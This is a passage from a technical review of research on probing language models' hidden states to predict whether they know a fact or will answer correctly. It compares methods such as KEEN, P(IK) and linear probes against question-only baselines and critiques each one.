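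The tokens "Senator" and "Players" may simply indicate what kind of thing the entity is. If Pythia does better on politicians and football clubs than on songs, or if the questions about them are easier, a probe could predict accuracy moderately well from the category alone. Gottesman and Geva did not compare KEEN with a predictor that uses only the entity's type or name, so we don't know how much of the correlation comes from the category.

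### From entities to single questions

KEEN cannot identify which fact about an entity is missing, and it cannot be used on questions without a named entity, such as how exercise influences mental health. The natural next step is to let the model process the whole question and use its hidden state at the end of the question, just before it answers.

This idea is older than KEEN. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model an extra output that estimates P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. P(IK) is not strictly a probe, because they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, which changed the hidden states.

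On new questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. It transferred less well to most other tasks. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage, where nearly all its scores were low. Training on other tasks as well raised these figures to 0.75 and 0.85.

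Kadavath and colleagues also relay an example that shows the difference between predicting success and measuring knowledge. Suppose we ask a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so a high P(IK) would be accurate even if the model doesn't know what a composite number is.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models unchanged and used an even simpler probe than KEEN. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then had the model answer. Next they averaged the hidden states for the questions it got right (**μ**₁) and for those it got wrong (**μ**₀). The difference between the two averages, **w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀, is a direction that points from wrong towards right. A new question with hidden state **h** gets the score

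score(**h**) = (**h** − **μ**) · **w** / ‖**w**‖,

where **μ** is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**. The score is positive if the question lies on the "right" side of the midpoint and negative if it lies on the other. The only setting to choose is the layer, and the best one usually lay between the middle of the model and the end.

They learned this direction from TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on separate sets of questions about which country a city is in, when notable people were born, and which country won an Olympic event. They compared the probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the question, converted into numbers by an OpenAI embedding model, and with the confidence each model stated when asked for a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

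| Test set | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On cities and people, the probe was better for all six, so its direction seems to capture something about the model's knowledge that still holds when the topic changes. The results on medals are less clear, because the text classifier did better for Qwen 2.5 7B and the two were almost level for Mistral 7B. On GSM8K no method worked, which fits P(IK)'s earlier difficulty with maths.

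About 160 questions were enough for the probe to find a reasonable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000.

Stated confidence may have performed poorly partly because models were asked for a percentage. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly, then compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". On factual questions, the AUROC of this measure rose from 0.52 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.82 for the one with 32 billion. Larger models can apparently provide a fair estimate without a probe.

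The tests in *No Answer Needed* can't show whether scoring each question separately identifies the particular fact a model is missing. The cities set has one question per city and the people set has one per person, so a probe could do well on both by responding to how familiar the name is. Mistral 7B presumably knows a lot about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, but it gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and the probe scored that question among the highest of those the model got wrong. A better test would ask several questions about each entity and check whether the probe ranks the ones the model can answer above the ones it can't.

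The labels need checking too, because the same list of examples gives 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935.

### Is the signal about the model or about the question?

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without detecting anything about what the model has stored. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three ways this happens. A model may do better in some domains than others, so the topic alone predicts success. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones, so the form of the question also predicts success. Some data sets accept only one of several correct answers, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have these faulty labels. For example, if physics is the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli, the answer "mathematics"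 is marked wrong.

They propose to estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's knowledge ≈ performance of the full probe − performance from the question alone.

This check is useful, but it can subtract too much. A famous name in a question predicts success partly because the model learned more about famous people. The text and the hidden state then carry the same information about what the model knows, and the subtraction attributes all of it to the text.

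Another approach is to see whether one model's hidden states can predict another model's success. In an early example, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on Llama2-7B's hidden states at the end of a request. It predicted whether the response would be reliable with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 types of task. They labelled only responses on which three automatic measures agreed, which probably made the task easier. When they used Mistral-7B's hidden states to predict Llama's performance on question answering, accuracy fell only from about 83% to 81%, so most of what the network needed was evidently not specific to Llama.

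In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the hidden states of the other two models, using the same questions. For two of the three models, a probe on another model did about as well as the model's own probe on the full set of factual questions.

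The explanation is that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, each model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, for all three models and all three factual data sets. In maths they had no advantage even on these questions. So hidden states seem to contain some information about what a particular model has stored, but it improves prediction only modestly, and prediction was much less accurate overall on the questions where the models differed.

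The newest results suggest that the size of the difference depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the best of several classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its words and length. One of the test sets was PopQA. Kazei balanced the data so that half the answers were correct and guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. These are the gains from adding hidden states:

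| Model | Gain over the question alone on PopQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points |

Llama's gain was also large on TriviaQA, at about 21 points, and most of it remained when Kazei trained the probe on one data set and tested it on another. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B mostly failed to transfer between data sets. This result disagrees somewhat with *No Answer Needed*, where probes on Qwen and Mistral models transferred well between factual topics, though those models had at least 7 billion parameters.

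To explain why Llama stands out, Kazei points to a step in the training of Llama 3 in which Meta tested what the model knew and trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The explanation is plausible because that training would reward a model for separating what it knows from what it doesn't. Size does not explain the result, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, but only one model family shows the effect, so some other difference between the families could be responsible.

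This matters less for predicting errors on a fixed set of questions, where any signal that works will do, including the topic. It matters more for comparing two models, or the same model before and after fine-tuning. A fixed classifier that uses only the question's text will give the same score each time, even if the model has learned or lost the fact in between. KEEN's scores for an entity rise after the model is trained on texts about it, which is some evidence that the probe depends on more than the entity's name.

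### When the model thinks before it answers

All of these probes are based on the assumption that the hidden state just before the answer largely determines whether the answer will be right. This assumption is less reasonable when the model first generates hundreds or thousands of tokens of thinking. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examines this on maths and programming problems. Its most useful case is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings that change how much it thinks.

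They took hidden states from the end of the prompt and trained probes to predict whether the model would solve a problem. A maths problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was correct. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three sets of maths problems:

| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
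| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

With more reasoning, the model solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would solve. The non-linear probe, a small neural network, made up most of that decline at the high reasoning setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information about success is still there, but in a form a linear probe can't use.

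The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. One of the three sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B solved all but two of them (93.3%) with high reasoning. A third of the average in the bottom row therefore depends on how each probe happened to rank those two problems.

A larger test with 2,975 competition problems showed the decline but not the recovery. The probes predicted how often the model solved each problem. The linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 with low reasoning to 0.40 with high reasoning, and the non-linear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

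The text classifier doesn't use the hidden states at all, yet its correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.25, a proportionally larger drop than the linear probe's. At least part of the decline must therefore come from the outcomes themselves becoming harder to predict. When a model solves nearly everything, the few remaining failures may depend on a mistake partway through its thinking, which can't be predicted from the question or the initial hidden state. The hidden states still predicted the problems' difficulty for human students almost equally well at all three settings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84.

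The length of a model's reasoning is no substitute for a probe. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including many that it could reliably solve.

Probes do better on a model that starts answering straight away. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which does not generate separate thinking, on 444 programming tasks. A probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88, which fell to 0.84 after the linear effect of prompt length was removed. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. For GPT-OSS-20B on tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found only 0.67 to 0.71. The models and measures of success also differ, so thinking may explain only part of this gap.

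Length is also a rather weak control for programming tasks. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a classifier based on the words of the task scored 0.86, not far below the probe's 0.91.

These results are about maths and code, and recalling a fact may work differently. Still, GPT-5 knew roughly a fifth of the WikiProfile facts only when it could think first. A probe trained on answers given without thinking would tend to classify such facts as unknown, so its scores would be too low for a model that normally thinks. A probe trained on answers given after thinking would have to predict from the question alone whether thinking will help the model recall the fact.

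A compromise is to wait until the model has done some of its reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that does this for Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76. Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, and some classifiers that used only the visible text did about as well as those that used the hidden states.

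Fu and colleagues tried something similar by interrupting Qwen2.5-7B at different points in its solutions to maths problems and asking whether it could solve them. As the solution grew longer, the model moved towards a firm yes or no. But they measured how well these early judgements predicted the model's own final judgement, not how well they predicted whether the solution was correct, so the model may have become more certain without becoming better at recognising its mistakes.

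## Does the estimate show knowledge, or only recognition of a name?

A probe such as KEEN may predict a model's accuracy just by detecting whether a name is familiar, since models do better on famous entities than on obscure ones. Or it could be responding to something even more superficial, such as a name's spelling or number of tokens, or the wording of the question.

Brzezinka tests these explanations in some detail in two single-author preprints. Both centre on Polish entities, so other researchers still need to repeat the work in other languages. The first, which is the source of the invented athlete Roman Lewandowicz, covers four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The second, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), extends the work to twelve models and to entities at every level of popularity.

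The Bielik study covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category, for a total of 504 prompts per model. KEEN reads the hidden states at the last token of the name. Brzezinka instead measured at the last token of the prompt, because an unusual string of letters can affect the activations at the name itself, regardless of what the model knows.

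### Measuring how widely the activity is spread

Besides an ordinary probe, Brzezinka used two measures of dispersion that need no training. The idea is that recalling something about Chopin might activate a few neurons strongly, while an unknown name might produce weaker activity across many.

Both measures use the activations inside an MLP at one layer, with one number *a* for each neuron. Squaring each number and dividing by the sum of the squares gives every neuron *i* a share of the activity:

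*p*(*i*) = *a*(*i*)² / Σ *a*(*j*)².

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy are then

IPR = Σ *p*(*i*)², and entropy = −Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*).

Here are both for a layer with only four neurons (the numbers are made up):

| Activations | Shares | IPR | 1/IPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, −7, 1, 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| 5, 5, −5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.39 |

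We can read 1/IPR as the effective number of active neurons. This number is close to 2 in the top row, where two neurons account for nearly all the activity, and 4 in the bottom row, where all four contribute equally. Concentrated activity therefore has a high IPR and low entropy.

In real models, a few neurons take enormous values for almost any input and would dominate both measures, so Brzezinka clipped the highest 1% of activations. In a check on the smallest model, this setting gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the three alternatives. The result for any one layer was much less stable. At layer 22, the best layer with 1% clipping, the AUROC for entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.51 when Brzezinka clipped the highest 5% instead. The overall separation seems real, but it would be a mistake to attach much meaning to a particular layer.

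### Famous, obscure and invented names

The better of the two dispersion measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, in all four groups and at every model size. The probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table gives more detail for athletes. Its last column shows how well the number of tokens in the name alone separates famous from invented athletes.

| Bielik model | Famous or invented: probe | Famous or invented: dispersion | Famous or obscure: dispersion | Obscure or invented: dispersion | Famous or invented: token count |
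|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Some of this comes from choosing the best result. Each model has between 32 and 60 layers, and Brzezinka reported the best layer and the better measure, counting a separation in either direction as a success. Chance alone would therefore produce a score well above 0.5. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the selection each time. For dispersion, 95% of the shuffled runs scored below about 0.71. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure using half of the names and tested them on the other half, the average score was still 0.93 to 0.97.

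Token counts are not the main explanation either. The names of invented athletes tend to have slightly more tokens, but for writers and musicians, token count separated famous from invented names no better than guessing, while dispersion still reached 0.95 to 0.98.

The separation was just as good between famous and obscure athletes, a comparison that includes no invented names. This is the study's best evidence that the models' activations differ between names that were common in their training data and names that were not. But dispersion also separated obscure from invented athletes, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, and this should have been hard if only familiarity mattered. The invented names may look slightly wrong, or some of the obscure athletes may have appeared a few times in the training data.

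Brzezinka also ran the test on two Gemma-4 models, which are not specialised in Polish. Dispersion separated famous cities and writers from invented ones about as well as it did in Bielik (0.92 to 1.00), but it was less effective for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87). The "famous" athletes and musicians are mostly famous in Poland, and the Gemma models could generate little information about the athletes. The measure apparently depends on what was in a particular model's training data, as a measure of familiarity should.

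### Familiar names and wrong facts

If the same measures also detect knowledge, they should separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded each model's five answers per athlete twice, once strictly and once leniently. The strict grading required every answer to be fully correct, and it marked some answers wrong because they hit the length limit. The lenient grading allowed omissions and cut-off sentences but still counted invented achievements as errors. The last two columns use the lenient grades.

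| Bielik model | All five answers correct, strict | All five answers correct, lenient | Right or wrong: dispersion | Right or wrong: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest did, but under strict grading there was no famous athlete it described correctly in all five answers.

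Most of the AUROCs in the last two columns are weak evidence. With only 42 names and a choice of dozens of layers, chance could easily produce 0.75. The 0.83 for the smallest model depends on only six athletes that the model described correctly. The 0.93 for the largest model is more interesting, but only nine athletes are in the "wrong" group, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive.

The hidden states may still contain information about which answers will be right, because this test had few examples. The probe in *No Answer Needed* found a reasonable direction with about 160 questions, nearly four times the number of famous athletes here. But the results do show that a near-perfect score on famous and invented names is very weak evidence that a model's facts are right.

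A model can recognize a person's name but get a particular fact about them wrong, because a text can make the name familiar without stating that fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that an entity's prominence greatly improved recognition of its name but only weakly improved knowledge of dates. The paper suggests that the training text has to mention each fact often enough for a model to learn it, however famous the entity is.

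### Does familiarity rise with popularity?

Famous names are easy to separate from invented ones, so Brzezinka's second study also includes less famous real entities. It uses 1,200 real entities from the same four groups and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka sorted the real entities into deciles by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia, trained the probe to separate the three most popular deciles from the invented names, and then measured the rank correlation between the probe's scores and page views among the real entities.

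| Family | Training | Rank correlation with page views, by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Mainly for Polish | 0.35 (1.5B), 0.43 (4.5B), 0.44 (7B), 0.57 (11B) |
| PLLuM | Other models with further Polish training | 0.29 (4B), 0.36 (8B), 0.28 (12B) |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09 (E4B), 0.09 (12B) |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 0.08 (1.7B), 0.00 (4B), 0.11 (14B) |

Familiarity rose somewhat with popularity in all seven Polish-adapted models, but hardly at all in the other five. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 barely improved between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The way Brzezinka trained the probe doesn't explain it either. Using popular entities as the positive examples ties the probe's scores to popularity, but the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 probes had the same kind of training.

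PLLuM's developers continued the pretraining of existing models on Polish text, so each PLLuM model can be compared with the model it was built from. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 with Mistral-NeMo-12B as the base, and from 0.19 to 0.36 with Llama-3.1-8B. The two models in each pair have the same size, architecture and tokenizer, so the extra Polish text is the most likely cause of the increase, although the PLLuM models also had their own instruction tuning. Because the study covers only four model families, these pairs are better evidence than the general difference between Polish-adapted and multilingual models.

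On the second study's graded scale, familiarity improves with model size, from 0.35 to 0.57. This improvement didn't appear in the first study, where every Bielik model separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Familiarity and accuracy therefore grow less independently than the Bielik study seemed to suggest. The stronger argument for distinguishing them is that familiarity is so poor at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes.

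Page views are only a rough guide to what a model has read. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. The average rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.76, but the sample contained only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities of each type, which raises the correlation. It was 0.41 within the most frequent group and 0.10 within the rarest, with zero correlation for rare people.

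The same thing seems to have happened in Brzezinka's work. In a pilot using the real names from the first study, which are all either famous or obscure, familiarity correlated with page views at an average of 0.75 across six models. No model's correlation was close to that once the list included entities in between. In the lower deciles, even a perfect measure of familiarity might show almost no correlation with page views, so the figures in the table are probably too low.

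Accuracy rose with popularity too. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least popular decile and 68% of the time in the most popular. We would expect this whether or not familiarity measures knowledge, since familiarity and knowledge both depend on how much the model has read about the entity. In two models, Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the probe's score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type. This is some evidence that the score carries information that popularity doesn't, though Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real entities in that test.

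### Spelling and the wording of the question

Invented names tend to show signs of being invented, such as repeated surname endings or unlikely combinations of first name and surname. In the second study, Brzezinka matched the invented names to the real ones by number of tokens, then trained classifiers to tell them apart using only the letters. The best one, which used short runs of letters, reached an AUROC of 0.786. The hidden-state probes reached 0.859 for Qwen3-14B, 0.871 for Gemma-4-12B, 0.903 for PLLuM-12B and 0.934 for Bielik-11B.

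So the probes detect something that this classifier does not, but their advantage is only 0.07 to 0.15. An AUROC of 0.859 looks like a strong result for familiarity when compared with guessing, but a modest one when compared with a classifier that uses only spelling. The advantage is also smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma-4, whose scores separate real from invented names but barely change between the least and most popular entities. We would expect roughly this pattern from a probe that responds mainly to the form of the name.

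Dispersion did worse than the spelling classifier, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.75. It had reached at least 0.95 in the first study, but there it only had to separate invented names from famous ones. The comparison puts dispersion at a disadvantage, because the spelling classifier was trained on labelled examples and dispersion was not. Still, the spelling classifier is the better choice for screening out invented names.

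Passing a spelling test does not rule out every shortcut. Brzezinka did not control for how common each part of a name is. "Roman" and "Lewandowicz" may appear at very different rates in a model's training data without ever appearing together, and the model's hidden states could reflect this.

The wording of the question can also interfere with the estimate. In the first study, Brzezinka asked "Who is X?" about people and "What is X?" about cities. Probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on another (AUROC of at least 0.985), but the AUROC fell as low as 0.64 when a probe trained on cities was tested on athletes.

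To check whether the wording was responsible, Brzezinka repeated the test using the same prompt for cities and writers, "What do you know about X?" Probes trained on writers then separated famous from invented cities perfectly or almost perfectly in all four models. But probes trained on cities still scored only about 0.82 on writers in the two largest models. The wording evidently causes some of the loss, and the rest has no tested explanation. KEEN avoids the wording problem by using the same prompt for every entity.

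### When is it fair to call the score knowledge?

Above all, the labels must come from the model's answers. Brzezinka's probe is trained to distinguish popular names from invented ones, without data on whether the model's answers are right, so "familiarity" is the correct word for its score. Ferrando and colleagues instead label an entity as known or unknown by asking the model about its attributes, such as a player's birthplace and teams. Labels based on fame would be misleading even for very popular subjects. In the most popular group that Cheang and colleagues tested, LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly only 52% of the time.

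Even when labels are based on the model's answers, the estimate may reflect an entity's popularity rather than the model's knowledge of it, because accuracy rises with popularity. Researchers can test this by comparing entities that are about equally popular but differ in how well the model answers questions about them. If there are too few such entities, researchers can build the best predictor possible from page views, entity type and the spelling of the name, then report how much adding the hidden states improves its predictions.

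This predictor can be surprisingly good. Seo and colleagues used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which can hold very little factual knowledge, to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. From the question alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six data sets. They then took the data set where it did best, ParaRel, and drew the training and test questions from different domains. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, while that of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's advantage over the encoder therefore grew from 6 points to about 13.

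Invented names are a useful control because a model has no facts about them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes this control in NameRank, which asks 36 models an open question about an entity and counts how many give a true, specific fact that they could not have guessed from the prompt. Invented people scored 0.02 or less. Invented research papers scored 0.06, since a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about. A knowledge score should be similarly close to zero for invented names, and a study should report this baseline for each type of entity.

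Invented names also have to be convincing. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen asked two people to rate invented and rare real entities without relying on a model's opinion. The raters found them about equally plausible but judged the invented ones less specific, a difference a probe might detect. Brzezinka suggests that future work could make a better comparison by using real entities that became known only after a model's training ended, because a probe couldn't recognize their names from patterns in how names are invented.

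Another good test is to change the name but keep the entity. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when they used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In 23.7% of cases in an initial test on PopQA, swapping the usual name for an alternative changed whether Pythia's answer was right.

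When an entity's name changes, a probe's score should follow the change in the model's accuracy. If the model can recall Guetta's occupation under only one name, a score meant to predict its answers should be lower for the other. If the score falls for every rare spelling, even those that don't affect the answers, it is measuring the spelling.

A study should also check how much the probe could have learned by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. If the probe learns these nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A study of entities should therefore test the probe on names it has not seen, and repeat any choice of layer each time it shuffles the labels, as Brzezinka did.

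KEEN is more likely than Brzezinka's scores to measure knowledge, because Gottesman and Geva trained it on the model's accuracy. Running it on invented names too would be a useful test. KEEN pulls low scores towards the average, so we wouldn't expect invented names to score zero, but they should score no higher than real entities about which the model gets every question wrong.

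## Do models hold facts about an entity that they never state?

KEEN predicts a model's accuracy, so it leaves out facts the model has stored but doesn't produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) looks for such facts by examining how a model ranks many possible answers to a question, rather than which answer it gives.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Suppose we have a question *q*, some correct answers to it and some plausible incorrect ones. Different ways of writing the right answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", count as separate correct answers. A scoring method *S* uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge is then

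K(*q*; *S*) = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs,

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and random scores give about 0.5. To measure knowledge of a fact, one averages K over different phrasings of the question. The result resembles an AUROC computed separately for each question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success.

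K depends on the scoring method, so we can measure hidden knowledge by comparing K across methods. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

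One of the examples in the paper is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo Buses makes the B58, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores for two correct and three incorrect answers (the original example has a fourth incorrect answer, Stellantis):

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 (lowest) | 0.465 |
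| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.028 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. "Volvo" has a higher output probability than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but a lower one than "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" has a lower one than all three. The correct answer is therefore more probable in two of the six pairs, so K is 0.33. The probe scores both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K is 1 by that measure.

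K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe scored even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so if it were used as a true-or-false test with a cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer in the table.

The example is also easier than it looks, because the question contains the word "Volvo". Choosing the answer that shares a word with the question would get all six pairs right, with no knowledge of buses. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the expected answer, but this one passed the filter because the full answer, "Volvo Buses", does not appear in it.

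### The scores they compared

The first external score is the probability that the model would generate the answer *a*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

The first score tends to penalise long answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. The second score corrects for length by taking the *n*th root, P(*a* | *q*)^(1/*n*). For example, a two-token answer with a probability of 0.01 gets a normalised score of 0.1.

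The third, P(True), shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "correct" when its only options are "correct" and "incorrect". On the six pairs above, the length-normalised score gets one right and P(True) gets three. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980, which counts against it.

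The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one sampled from the model with high randomness.

They chose questions that the model could answer because, if the correct examples came from questions it knew the answers to and the incorrect ones from questions it didn't, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question. The probe could then do well without being able to tell which of several answers to the same question is right.

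### How much knowledge was hidden?

The test used about 1,700 questions per model, all based on Wikidata facts. They covered four relations: whom a person married, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist, and who wrote a book. Lucky guesses are rare because each relation has many possible answers, and a question usually has only one right answer. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

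For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more. They added the expected answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, then judged which answers were correct. Exact matching would have missed 60 to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. To limit computation, they used only one phrasing of each question.

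The probe gave a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every combination of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did particularly well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small.

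For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. When the answer also had to have a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases. Judging by the published counts, the models gave over 200 different answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first. But "never generated" means only that the answer didn't appear in 1,000 attempts. The model may still be able to produce it, though with 95% confidence it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time.

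A larger gap in K doesn't necessarily mean that a model could answer many more questions. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose one final answer to each question, with the following accuracy:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Probe's first choice among sampled answers | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe's first choice when the true answer is always included | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

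Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by the pairwise measure but gained the least from the probe. This can happen because K counts every incorrect answer that ranks below a correct one, including far-fetched answers. The probe answers a question correctly only if it ranks a correct answer above all the incorrect ones, so a single persistent mistake such as "BMW" is enough to make it fail.

The table also shows how much better the models would do if they generated the right candidates. Including the true answer among the candidates added 9 to 12 points for Llama and Mistral, and 4 for Gemma.

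### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison may be unfair to the external scores, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples and they learned from none. Gekhman and colleagues kept facts from the test set out of the training set, so the probe couldn't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned what correct answers tend to look like. In training, the correct answers were the model's greedy answers and matched Wikidata's wording, whereas the incorrect ones came from very random sampling and may have looked odd. The true answers added to the test also had Wikidata's wording, which could have given them an advantage.

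We could test this by including the expected answer to a different question, such as another author's name, among the candidates. If the probe often ranked that answer first too, it would be responding to the form of the answer. Training a classifier on the text of the questions and answers alone would also help.

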